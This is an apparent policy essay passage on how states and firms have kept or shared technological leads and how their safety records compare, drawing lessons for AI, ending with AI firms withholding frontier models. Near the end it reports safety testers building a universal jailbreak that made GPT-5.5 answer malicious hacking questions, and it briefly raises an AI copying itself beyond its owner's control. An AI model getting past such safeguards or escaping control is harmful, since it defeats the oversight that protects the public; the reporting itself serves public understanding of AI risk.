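Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces. He found a way round the problem in a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards, so that an eavesdropper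 could not make out the speech. Ellis realised that a secure message needs no shared key if the recipient helps to encrypt it, and in 1970 he wrote a secret report proving that this was possible.

In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15 and the message 7 becomes 13, because 7¹⁵ divided by 15 leaves 13. Anyone who knows the primes can easily turn 13 back into 7. An eavesdropper has to work out the primes from N, which is impractical with ordinary computers if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

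The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three others at MIT described a close variant of Cocks's method in April 1977. GCHQ had therefore been about six years ahead on the idea and a little over three on the method. NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* confirms that GCHQ stayed silent until 1997. By then its lead had been over for two decades. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only when secrecy clearly has no further benefit.

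GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography did the armed forces little good. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device to use public-key methods dates from the 1980s, long after academics had published them. Most of the benefit went to the public, because banks and online shops built their security on the published versions.

The other secret belonged to a company. In 1974 a team at IBM was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and government offices, and knew of an attack that outsiders had not discovered. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes it from the inside. In this attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, someone encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. The cipher mixes the same key k into both messages, a and b, so the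 key cancels out when the attacker compares them:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The attacker can follow this difference through the cipher without knowing the key, and the patterns it leaves in the output eventually reveal the key.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) so that an attack called differential cryptanalysis would need more than 100 trillion chosen messages. After talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), IBM kept the attack secret, because it worked on many other ciphers and publishing it would have given up a US advantage over other countries. Outsiders began to work it out in 1988 and published it from 1990, so the secret lasted about sixteen years. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, note that Coppersmith revealed IBM's earlier knowledge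 shortly before their book went to the publisher.

Secrecy helped DES's users in one way, since the design protected them from an attack they had never heard of. But many people suspected that the unexplained design concealed a trap door. Coppersmith denies this, but he was one of the designers. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short key was enough, and in 1998 campaigners built a machine that broke DES in under three days by trying one key after another.

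### GPS: sharing a weaker version

The US armed forces began developing GPS in 1973 to guide troops, ships and weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. President Reagan then promised that civilian aircraft of all countries could use GPS free of charge once it was ready. The military kept an encrypted signal for itself, and from 1990 it deliberately reduced the accuracy of the civilian one to about 100 metres.

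The blurring soon became hard to justify. A receiver at a known location could measure the error and broadcast a correction, and the US Coast Guard ran such a service. The military switched the blurring off during the Gulf War because many of its soldiers were using civilian receivers. President Clinton ended it for good in May 2000, making civilian GPS roughly ten times as accurate.

By then the military could block the civilian GPS signal in a particular region, so the US gave up little that it still valued. It also gained influence, because industries around the world came to rely on satellites that the American military controls. China and the European Union built their own systems partly to escape this dependence.

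### Bell Labs and the forced licences of 1956

In the mid-twentieth century, the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and made more than 90% of its equipment. Its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. Two years later the US government sued to break the company up. Bell did not want to look like a monopolist while the case was open, so it offered transistor licences to everyone on standard terms. In April 1952 it spent nine days teaching the technology to representatives of 40 companies, and 30 of those companies paid a $25,000 advance for a licence.

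The Department of Defense lobbied against breaking up Bell because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. A 1956 settlement kept Bell intact but barred it from other industries and required it to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. The armed forces might similarly protect an AI company they depend on.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured how much other inventors used Bell's patents by counting citations, since new patents cite the older ones they build on. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technical field and number of early citations. Both groups received citations at about the same rate until 1954. Between 1955, when companies could see the settlement coming, and 1960, other companies cited Bell's patents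 17% more than they otherwise would have, or about 13.5 citations a year per hundred patents instead of 11.5.

The increase was 32% among young, small companies and individual inventors, and about 6% among the rest. General Electric and three other large companies that already shared patents with Bell cited Bell's work no more than before, which suggests that the licences caused the change. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives a rough value of up to $5.8 billion for the additional patents.

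Telephone equipment was the exception. Bell's operating companies still bought everything from Bell's own factories, so a competitor with a free patent license had almost nobody to sell to. If an AI company published its models but controlled most of the chips that could run them, outsiders might gain just as little.

Citations to transistor patents rose by 52%. The increase began in 1953, soon after Bell introduced standard licences, and did not grow much when the fee fell to zero in 1956. Being able to get a licence seems to have mattered more than its price. Bell kept investing in research, and the staff of Bell Labs doubled between 1950 and 1960. But regulators allowed Bell a set return on its investments, and no AI company has that security.

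### The public genome project and Celera

The Human Genome Project and the company Celera sequenced the human genome at the same time under nearly opposite rules. Publicly funded laboratories in six countries carried out the project, which began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. From 1996 they had to post new data online within 24 hours, and a laboratory that didn't could expect this to count against its next funding application. Celera started in 1998 and planned to finish in three years. The public project then moved its deadline up to 2003. Both published drafts in February 2001, and the public project finished in April 2003.

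Celera sequenced 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, before the public project, which sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003. Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access and had to negotiate a licence for any product. They knew the data would be free within two years, but "They didn't want to wait for it," said Craig Venter, Celera's head.

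*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) examines how Celera's terms affected later research. Among genes that first appeared in 2001, Celera's had an average of 1.2 papers by 2009 on their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for the rest. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because public laboratories had picked out many medically promising genes early. Adjusting for the attention each gene had received before 2001 reduces the difference to 20–30%.

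Williams followed the same genes over time to rule out the remaining bias. A gene attracted about 0.11 fewer papers a year while Celera's terms applied, and the number rose as soon as the gene became public. Williams also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that did so in 2003. Earlier research did not predict which genes would become public later, so the timing was close to random. The two groups soon drew similar numbers of new papers, but researchers knew less about the later group for years. They seem to have lost about a year of progress to the extra year of restrictions and never made it up.

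Sampat and Williams later found no such effect from gene patents, according to Watzinger and colleagues. The damage may therefore have come more from Celera's contracts than from private ownership in general.

Celera's arrival may still have done more good than harm, because many observers think it made the public project hurry. Celera's restrictions covered 1,047 genes for about one year and 635 for about two, or roughly 2,300 gene-years. Making all 27,882 known genes available one month earlier would gain about as many gene-years. If all genes are equally valuable, Celera needed to speed up the project by only a month to make up for its restrictions. But this calculation leaves out any harm from speed, which would matter for an AI that needed more safety work.

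### Who hid, who sold and who published

| Lead and owner | How long it lasted | What the owner withheld | Who gained | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, US | 4 years | Bombs, materials and designs | The US, though less than it hoped | Soviet research and spying |
| Public-key cryptography, GCHQ | 3–6 years | The whole idea | Mostly the public, after rediscovery | Academic research |
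| Differential cryptanalysis, IBM and the NSA | About 16 years | The method | DES users, and probably US codebreakers | Academic research |
| Accurate GPS, US military | About 10 years | Accuracy | The US military, then users everywhere | Corrections that undid the blurring, and a presidential decision |
| Transistor, Bell | About 4 years | Open licensing | New electronics companies | An antitrust suit |
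| Genes, Celera | 1–2 years | Free commercial use | Celera and its subscribers | A public competitor |

No owner in the table gave up a lead that it still wanted and could easily have kept. Bell shared the transistor because of a lawsuit, and Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of GPS signals when the blurring no longer worked well. The public genome project published everything immediately, but its funders had made this a condition before anyone knew which discoveries would be valuable. A coalition that wanted to share AI would probably also do best to make a binding commitment to do so before it had a lead.

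The firms mostly restricted access to their technology but didn't hide it, because they needed customers. Bell advertised the transistor, and Celera let people look at its data. IBM did hide a method of attacking ciphers, but it had talked to the NSA first and was not trying to sell the method. The states hid more than the firms did, and kept it hidden for longer than they needed to.

How long a secret lasted also depended on what outsiders could see. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and that knowledge alone helped those deciding whether to build one. GCHQ's method gave outsiders no such evidence, and AI that speeds up its owner's research might not either.

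### Missing secrets and self-improving technology

Six cases can't establish a rule, and a different selection might point the other way. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, which makes states look more restrained, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the well-documented nuclear case as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome.

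The selection is also biased towards secrets that came out. Historians can study GCHQ's discovery because GCHQ eventually chose to reveal it. A similar discovery that an agency never revealed and no outsider repeated would be missing from the table. Security states may therefore have kept some leads for much longer than these cases suggest.

Verification may also be harder for AI. Governments could detect nuclear tests and control uranium supplies without disrupting much other industry, whereas companies all over the world develop and use AI. An agreement like the one Baruch proposed would have to cover many more owners.

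AI might speed up its own improvement while its owner is ahead, but none of these earlier technologies did so by much. Transistors came closest, because computers made from them later helped engineers design better chips, but this took many years. The military value of nuclear weapons also levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, so the Soviet Union did not need to match the American arsenal bomb for bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off.

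## Accident records of state, military and private operators

Governments, armed forces and companies have all run reactors, mines and laboratories for decades. Their accident records are the most direct historical evidence of which kind of owner is more likely to be reckless. The theory of incomplete contracts predicts that private owners will cut costs at the expense of safety. A fair test has to compare operators that do the same work under the same rules, and few studies do this.

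### Power plants, hospitals and water systems

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private owners under two US environmental laws. They followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water systems under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for site features such as size, earlier violations and enforcement, local incomes and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

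| Outcome | Public owners compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the air rules in a year | 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent breach of the air rules | 20% more likely |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more |
| Failures to test water or report the results | 29% more |
| Fine after breaking the air rules | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely, but this could be chance |

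The absolute gaps between public and private operators are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke air pollution rules in a typical year, and public ownership added roughly one percentage point to the chance of a violation.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A company can usually pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a public manager has to ask politicians for the money. Regulators also have less power over public bodies. A fine on a city's water system falls on the people the law is meant to protect, and no regulator can threaten to shut down the US Navy. A public body can also get the law changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption from Congress.

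The difference in air violations was no longer statistically significant when the study included every type of facility. Public hospitals may also serve poorer areas and take on harder work, which the adjustments only partly capture. Only 15 of the power plants and 49 of the hospitals belonged to the federal government, so the study mainly covers cities and states. Its results still give some reason to doubt that public owners are safer because they do not seek profit. The explanation that regulators hesitate to fine public owners would apply more strongly to a security state, since a regulator would be even less likely to fine the Pentagon than a town.

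### American reactors after a sale

Around 2000, utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, and many people feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared how safety changed at the sold reactors and at the others over the same period. If unsafe events fell from ten a year to six at the sold reactors and from ten to eight elsewhere, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of two a year.

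Safety stayed the same or improved after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also ran more of the time, which could have led to more accidents. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants better because shutdowns cost them so much. For example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $720,000 each day it is shut down.

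The result is fragile. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they saw as problems with the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The two sides disagree about whether the sales helped, but neither found that they did harm.

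Hausman compares firms that could recover their costs from customers with firms that could not. Most of the sellers were investor-owned companies too, so this is not a comparison of states with firms. One strong regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, could shut down either kind of plant, and Hausman thinks the result might not hold without it. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs, having no future profits to protect. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and accident data are limited. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette assembled the largest collection of nuclear accidents and incidents then available for *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), and it had only 216 entries.

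The evidence from other industries is similar. US scientists found no widespread safety lapses after governments deregulated American airlines and railways and British nuclear power, according to edie's *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. But financial pressure was associated with poor safety records, especially in air and rail, though the cause was unclear, according to a University of Wisconsin–Madison account of research on deregulated industries. A rich AI company might therefore be more careful than one running out of money.

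### Chinese coal mines

In the 1990s, China's small township and village coal mines had almost ten times as many deaths per tonne of coal as its state mines, according to Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines*. Between 4,000 and 5,000 people a year died in the small mines. The difference suggests that state ownership saves lives, though it may have other causes.

These mines differed from state mines in much more than ownership. Many had fewer than ten workers, no proper ventilation and no licence, and some belonged to townships or villages rather than private owners. Their owners expected the government to close them, which left them no reason to invest in safety, as Jamestown Foundation's *The Shanxi Coal Mine Blast and the Failure of Safety Governance* points out. A statement to the U.S. Congress (2005) said Beijing had some control over safety in large state mines and virtually none in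 small private ones.

*Financial Leverage and Employee Death* (Nie and Zhao, 2015) compares coal companies more closely, using 22,076 yearly records from 2001 to 2006 and adjusting for company size, age, finances and province. It estimates that a company wholly owned by the state had about a third more deaths a year than a similar one wholly owned by individuals, so the apparent advantage of state mines reverses among larger companies. This result deserves little weight. In comparisons of changes within the same company, the effect of state ownership was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data also leave out the smallest mines and include an average of 469 deaths a year, about a tenth of the national total.

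Debt had a clearer effect. When a company's debt-to-asset ratio rose by ten percentage points, deaths rose by about 4%, apparently because it spent less on safety equipment. State mines also cut safety spending once they had to compete. Wang reports that in the late 1990s they were supposed to invest 840 million yuan a year in preventing gas explosions and similar accidents, but invested less than half of that. Some handed their shafts to subcontractors whose contracts were short, so they had little reason to make repairs that would outlast them.

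Coal-mining death rates differ far more between countries than between types of owner. In 2004 China had 3.08 deaths per million tonnes of coal, while the United States, where most mines are private, had 0.03. Geology explains part of this gap, because more American coal lies near the surface. But China's safety record improved greatly after 2003, and *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (Wright, 2021) concludes that government policy was central to the speed of that improvement.

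### Nuclear weapons and the limits of discipline

No American nuclear weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion, but the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents that happened between 1950 and 1980, and some came close to causing one. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single, simple switch had kept one of the bombs from exploding.

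In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether good management or luck explains the record. Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers, believe that people can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if leaders put safety first, backup systems are plentiful, staff train constantly and the organisation habitually learns from its mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. The US nuclear forces ought to be a good case for the high-reliability view, since they had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid mistakes.

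Sagan went through the records of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and found near misses that the public hadn't known about. At a base in Minnesota, a guard shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other bases, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun, until an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway flashing his lights.

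Backup systems can also cause accidents. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The plane was watching the radar base so that commanders would know whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. If it had hit the base and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the plane and the base, which would have looked very much like the start of a war.

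Sagan also found that military units often failed to learn from such events. Officers had reasons to hide or play down errors, and investigators tended to blame junior staff and leave the system as it was. High-reliability researchers can answer that all of these incidents ended safely, as their theory expects, but a long run without disaster is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be a 67% chance of getting through forty years without one. The near misses are stronger evidence than the good outcome, because in some of them several safeguards failed at once.

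### Plutonium and anthrax

The states that raced to build the bomb harmed many of their own people. In December 1949 the US deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine from its Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state, as a test to help it detect Soviet plants from the air. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned reactor, released about 15 curies of radioactive iodine. Hanford was run by private contractors, first DuPont, for a fee of one dollar, and then General Electric. But the government decided what to produce and how quickly, and covered the contractors' liability, so this section treats the government as the owner.

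The Soviet plant at Mayak in the Urals had a worse record. From 1949 its managers dumped radioactive waste into the Techa, a river that villagers drank from. In September 1957 the cooling system of a waste tank failed and the tank exploded. The authorities moved about 10,000 people away over the next two years without telling them why.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day. Soviet leaders could not admit the accident without admitting that they were breaking the treaty against biological weapons, and outsiders could not inspect the plant because the government did not acknowledge that it existed.

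The US Army's anthrax failure had a different cause. Its Dugway Proving Ground used radiation to kill anthrax spores, but staff checked samples too small to reveal survivors, and no outsider had checked their method. For about a decade Dugway shipped live anthrax as dead, eventually to almost 200 laboratories. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew live bacteria from one of these samples. Of 33 irradiated batches stored at Dugway, 17 still contained live spores. Nobody fell ill, and the Army does not seem to have hidden anything.

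Laboratory infection rates have varied more over time than one would guess from these stories. Fort Detrick, the centre of the American biological weapons programme, had 456 infections between 1943 and 1969, or just under 10 per million hours worked, which is at most 2 a year per 100 full-time workers. Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) counted 11 infections between 2004 and 2010 among roughly 10,000 people with permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens in US government, university and commercial laboratories, or about 0.016 a year per 100 people. Many of those people seldom handled the pathogens, so the figures overstate the improvement. Still, better safety cabinets, vaccines and rules have probably mattered more than who owned the laboratory.

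### The US Navy's reactors

The US naval reactor programme is the best example of military secrecy and safety going together. It has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) with no known reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran it for over thirty years, personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors. He placed representatives in shipyards who reported directly to him, and he had the authority to put safety ahead of a ship's schedule. Since 1982 the director's term has been eight years, which is long enough to live with the results of most decisions.

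The naval record is statistically less conclusive than it looks. Civilian power reactors have had three famous meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, 7,000 reactor-years would produce about one such accident on average, with a 35% chance of none. Naval reactors are also smaller than civilian ones. Other military reactors have done badly, including an experimental US Army reactor in Idaho that exploded in 1961 and killed its three operators.

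Like the US Navy, the Soviet navy was a secretive branch of a superpower's armed forces that put reactors in submarines. It had a series of deadly accidents, including a reactor cooling failure on the K-19 in 1961 and an explosion that killed ten people during refuelling near Vladivostok in 1985. Military ownership therefore cannot explain why the US Navy's safety record was so much better.

### Bhopal, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

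In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about 40 tonnes of toxic gas and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, was losing money, and had cut staff and maintenance. Managers had switched off the refrigeration meant to keep the chemical cool, and the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, but a saboteur would have done far less damage if the safety equipment had worked. The company settled with the Indian government for $470 million, less than $1,000 for each of the roughly half a million people who had breathed the gas. It could have paid much more, so limited liability in Shavell's sense was not the only thing that protected it. Weak courts and poor victims can also let a firm avoid paying for much of the harm it causes.

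The threat of a huge financial loss does not make a firm careful if the people making its daily decisions feel only the pressure to finish. The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 killed 11 workers, spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days and cost BP about $65 billion. BP had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, but the well was weeks behind schedule, and the crew and BP's supervisors explained away a failed pressure test and continued working.

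Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only nuclear accidents at the top level of the international scale, as MIT OpenCourseWare notes. A state owned Chernobyl, while Fukushima belonged to the investor-owned company TEPCO. In 2008 TEPCO's own staff calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site, which had defences against waves of about 6 metres. Managers asked for further study. They told the regulator of the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of around 14 metres arrived. The accident could have been far worse. In von Hippel and Schoeppner, in *Reducing the Danger from Fires in Spent Fuel Pools*| 

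the near miss is a fire in a pool of used fuel. If it had started and the wind had blown towards Tokyo, 35 million people might have had to move.

As with the two navies, owners of the same type had opposite results. Tohoku Electric, another investor-owned company, ran the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake. It had built the plant almost 15 metres above the sea, partly because one of its engineers had insisted on preparing for a very large tsunami. Onagawa shut down safely, and local people took shelter there.

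### Conditions that often come with an owner

If the type of owner explains so little, other differences between operators must explain more, and outside regulation has the best evidence behind it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that US reactors that went through longer licensing reviews later had fewer reportable safety events, even after many adjustments. Regulators also have to use their powers. In the 1990s the US Government Accountability Office found that weak enforcement had let safety problems at nuclear plants persist and grow, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*. Some regulators have also had conflicting duties. The agency that supervised BP's drilling also collected oil revenue for the government, and Japan's nuclear regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

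Secrecy does harm even within an organisation. In 1975 an accident at a reactor near Leningrad exposed dangerous features of a design later used at Chernobyl. Soviet officials did not explain them properly to the operators of other plants, and eleven years later the crew at Chernobyl ran their reactor in a state they did not know was dangerous. The US Navy was secretive towards outsiders but required its own people to report faults to headquarters. An AI developer could keep its methods from rivals while telling its own staff everything about its accidents.

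Every type of owner worked under time pressure. The United States at Hanford and the Soviet Union at Mayak were racing to build bombs, BP was behind schedule, and Chinese mine owners wanted to dig out what they could before the government closed their mines. States face more extreme emergencies than firms do, and a government that fears defeat will accept dangers that no commercial deadline would justify.

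It also matters who gets hurt. Submariners sleep a few dozen metres from their reactor, whereas Union Carbide's directors lived on a different continent from the Bhopal plant. Nie and Zhao calculate that before 2005, the compensation and fines for three deaths, roughly the toll for a million tonnes of Chinese coal, came to less than 1% of the gross profit on that coal. The authorities then raised the cost of a death several times, and the number of accidents in Nie and Zhao's sample fell from 353 to 84 in 2006. They think the higher cost was probably one of the main reasons.

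Technical culture is the hardest of these conditions to measure, and people are tempted to credit it whenever nothing has gone wrong. But an outsider could have described the practices of Rickover's programme before its safety record was known. Those practices are difficult to copy because they depended heavily on Rickover's stubbornness and his friends in Congress.

A security state's secret project tends to combine three of the bad conditions: it regulates itself, hides its errors and works in a hurry. A firm avoids some of them only if it has a strong regulator and the public can see what it does.

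### Accidents that come to light decades later

Any comparison of accident records favours operators that can keep accidents secret.

| Event | Year | When the public learned the main facts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford iodine release | 1949 | 1986 | 37 years |
| Mayak explosion | 1957 | 1976 from an exile, 1989 from the government | 19–32 years |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak | 1979 | 1992 | 13 years |
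| Bhopal gas leak | 1984 | Within hours | None |
| Deepwater Horizon explosion | 2010 | Within hours | None |

Suppose two operators each have one serious accident a year, but one reveals its accidents after a year and the other after 25 years. Someone looking back over the past 30 years will count 29 accidents at the first operator and 5 at the second, and will wrongly conclude that the second is almost six times safer. Recorded accident rates for secretive operators are therefore minimums, and they are least reliable for the most recent decades.

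Governments sometimes keep a rival's accidents secret. The CIA had reports of the Mayak disaster by about 1960 and kept them from the public. Official lists can also be selective. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013) describes a government study that found about 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in significant incidents or accidents between 1950 and 1968. Most were minor, but the Pentagon's list of 32 accidents gives little idea of how often something went wrong.

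Firms hide accidents too. TEPCO admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown" in the first days of the Fukushima accident. Wang reports that owners of small Chinese mines covered up deaths, often with the help of local officials. But a firm usually needs a government's cooperation to hide a large disaster for decades, while a state can silence witnesses and classify the files.

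An operator can also keep accidents out of the record by not looking for them. The public water systems in Konisky and Teodoro's study were more likely than private ones to skip tests and reports, so they may have had more health violations than were recorded. A careful operator that writes down every small fault can look worse than a careless one. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes many alarming test results may be testing more than its rivals.

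### How far the comparison carries over to AI

These records suggest that safety depends more on the conditions operators work under than on who owns them. The reactors Hausman studied stayed safe under market pressure because an independent regulator could shut them down, at great cost to their owners. The US government's review of the most capable AI models before release is voluntary, so AI companies do not yet face the same threat. Multinational projects have run too few dangerous plants to have a meaningful safety record, though ITER's partners did accept an outside regulator that could stop their work.

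Copies of an AI model share its faults, so they can all fail together. Suppose that each of 100 separately built reactors has a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault. On average one will have it, and the operators of the other 99 can learn from what happens there. If 100 data centres run copies of a model that has a 1% chance of such a fault, the expected number of faulty sites is still one, but there is a 99% chance that no site has the fault and a 1% chance that every site does. A good record so far would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and there might be no small accident to learn from.

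Distance also protects people less from AI accidents. Most of Hanford's iodine fell within a few hundred kilometres, and Dugway could write to every laboratory that had received its anthrax. Nobody could recall stolen model weights, or an AI that had copied itself to computers outside its owner's control. The people who run an AI project would be among the victims of a worldwide disaster, as submariners would be if their reactor failed. But they would bear only a tiny share of the harm, and unlike submariners they might not believe in the danger.

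The Navy also had time that an AI developer may not have. Rickover's engineers could spend years testing a new design before a crew took it to sea, and the Navy runs its reactors for decades. A developer whose models change every few months has to relearn what can go wrong with each one, and will face the most pressure to skip that work when a rival is close.

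## What AI companies have done with their strongest models

AI companies began withholding models in 2019, when even the best models could do little more than write convincing paragraphs. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but released only a version less than a tenth of the full size because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already ended OpenAI's lead in August, six months after the announcement, by publishing a copy they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

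Google held back for longer, and lost more by it. It described a strong chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021, but gave the public no access until August 2022, and then only through restricted demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to CNBC, Google's managers then told staff that a chatbot that made things up would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. A few weeks later The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. On 21 March 2023 Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to users in the US and Britain. The main change was that Google now had a competitor, since chatbots still made things up.

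Anthropic finished its first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it then, partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI had already started a race.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen users

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell the model to the public. Anthropic claims in the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw.

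Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven named partners: Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use, and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers. The aim was to let defenders fix their systems before other developers built similar models.

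Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a long report on its abilities and safety tests, the company states that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on catastrophic risk. Anthropic limited partners to cybersecurity work and judged the overall risk of catastrophe to be low. A voluntary restriction is better evidence of caution than one the company's rules required, but Anthropic could also end it at any time.

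Anthropic did not fully control when the public heard of the model, because Fortune had reported its existence in March after a data leak.

### A lead of about three weeks

On the day of the announcement, a source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model and would also give it only to a small set of companies, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. But by 30 April anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found its hacking skills comparable to those of Mythos Preview, as the developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the first results, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds those for a later version of Mythos Preview:

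| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, later version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking tasks solved | 68.6% | – | 71.4% |
| Complete attacks on a simulated company network | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| Complete attacks on a simulated industrial control system | None | 3 of 10 | None |

The difference on the expert tasks is within the margin of error. Six successes against three could also be luck, since two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The industrial test is better evidence that Anthropic was somewhat ahead. Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected target.

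The size of the lead also depends on how much help a weaker model gets. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, points to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more guidance from its user.

OpenAI relied on safeguards rather than limiting access to a short list of users, and the safeguards were weak at first. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious hacking question they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders about three weeks before a comparable model was on general sale. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because the public got the ability as soon as the less cautious of the two companies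 was ready to sell it.

### From fifty partners to the public

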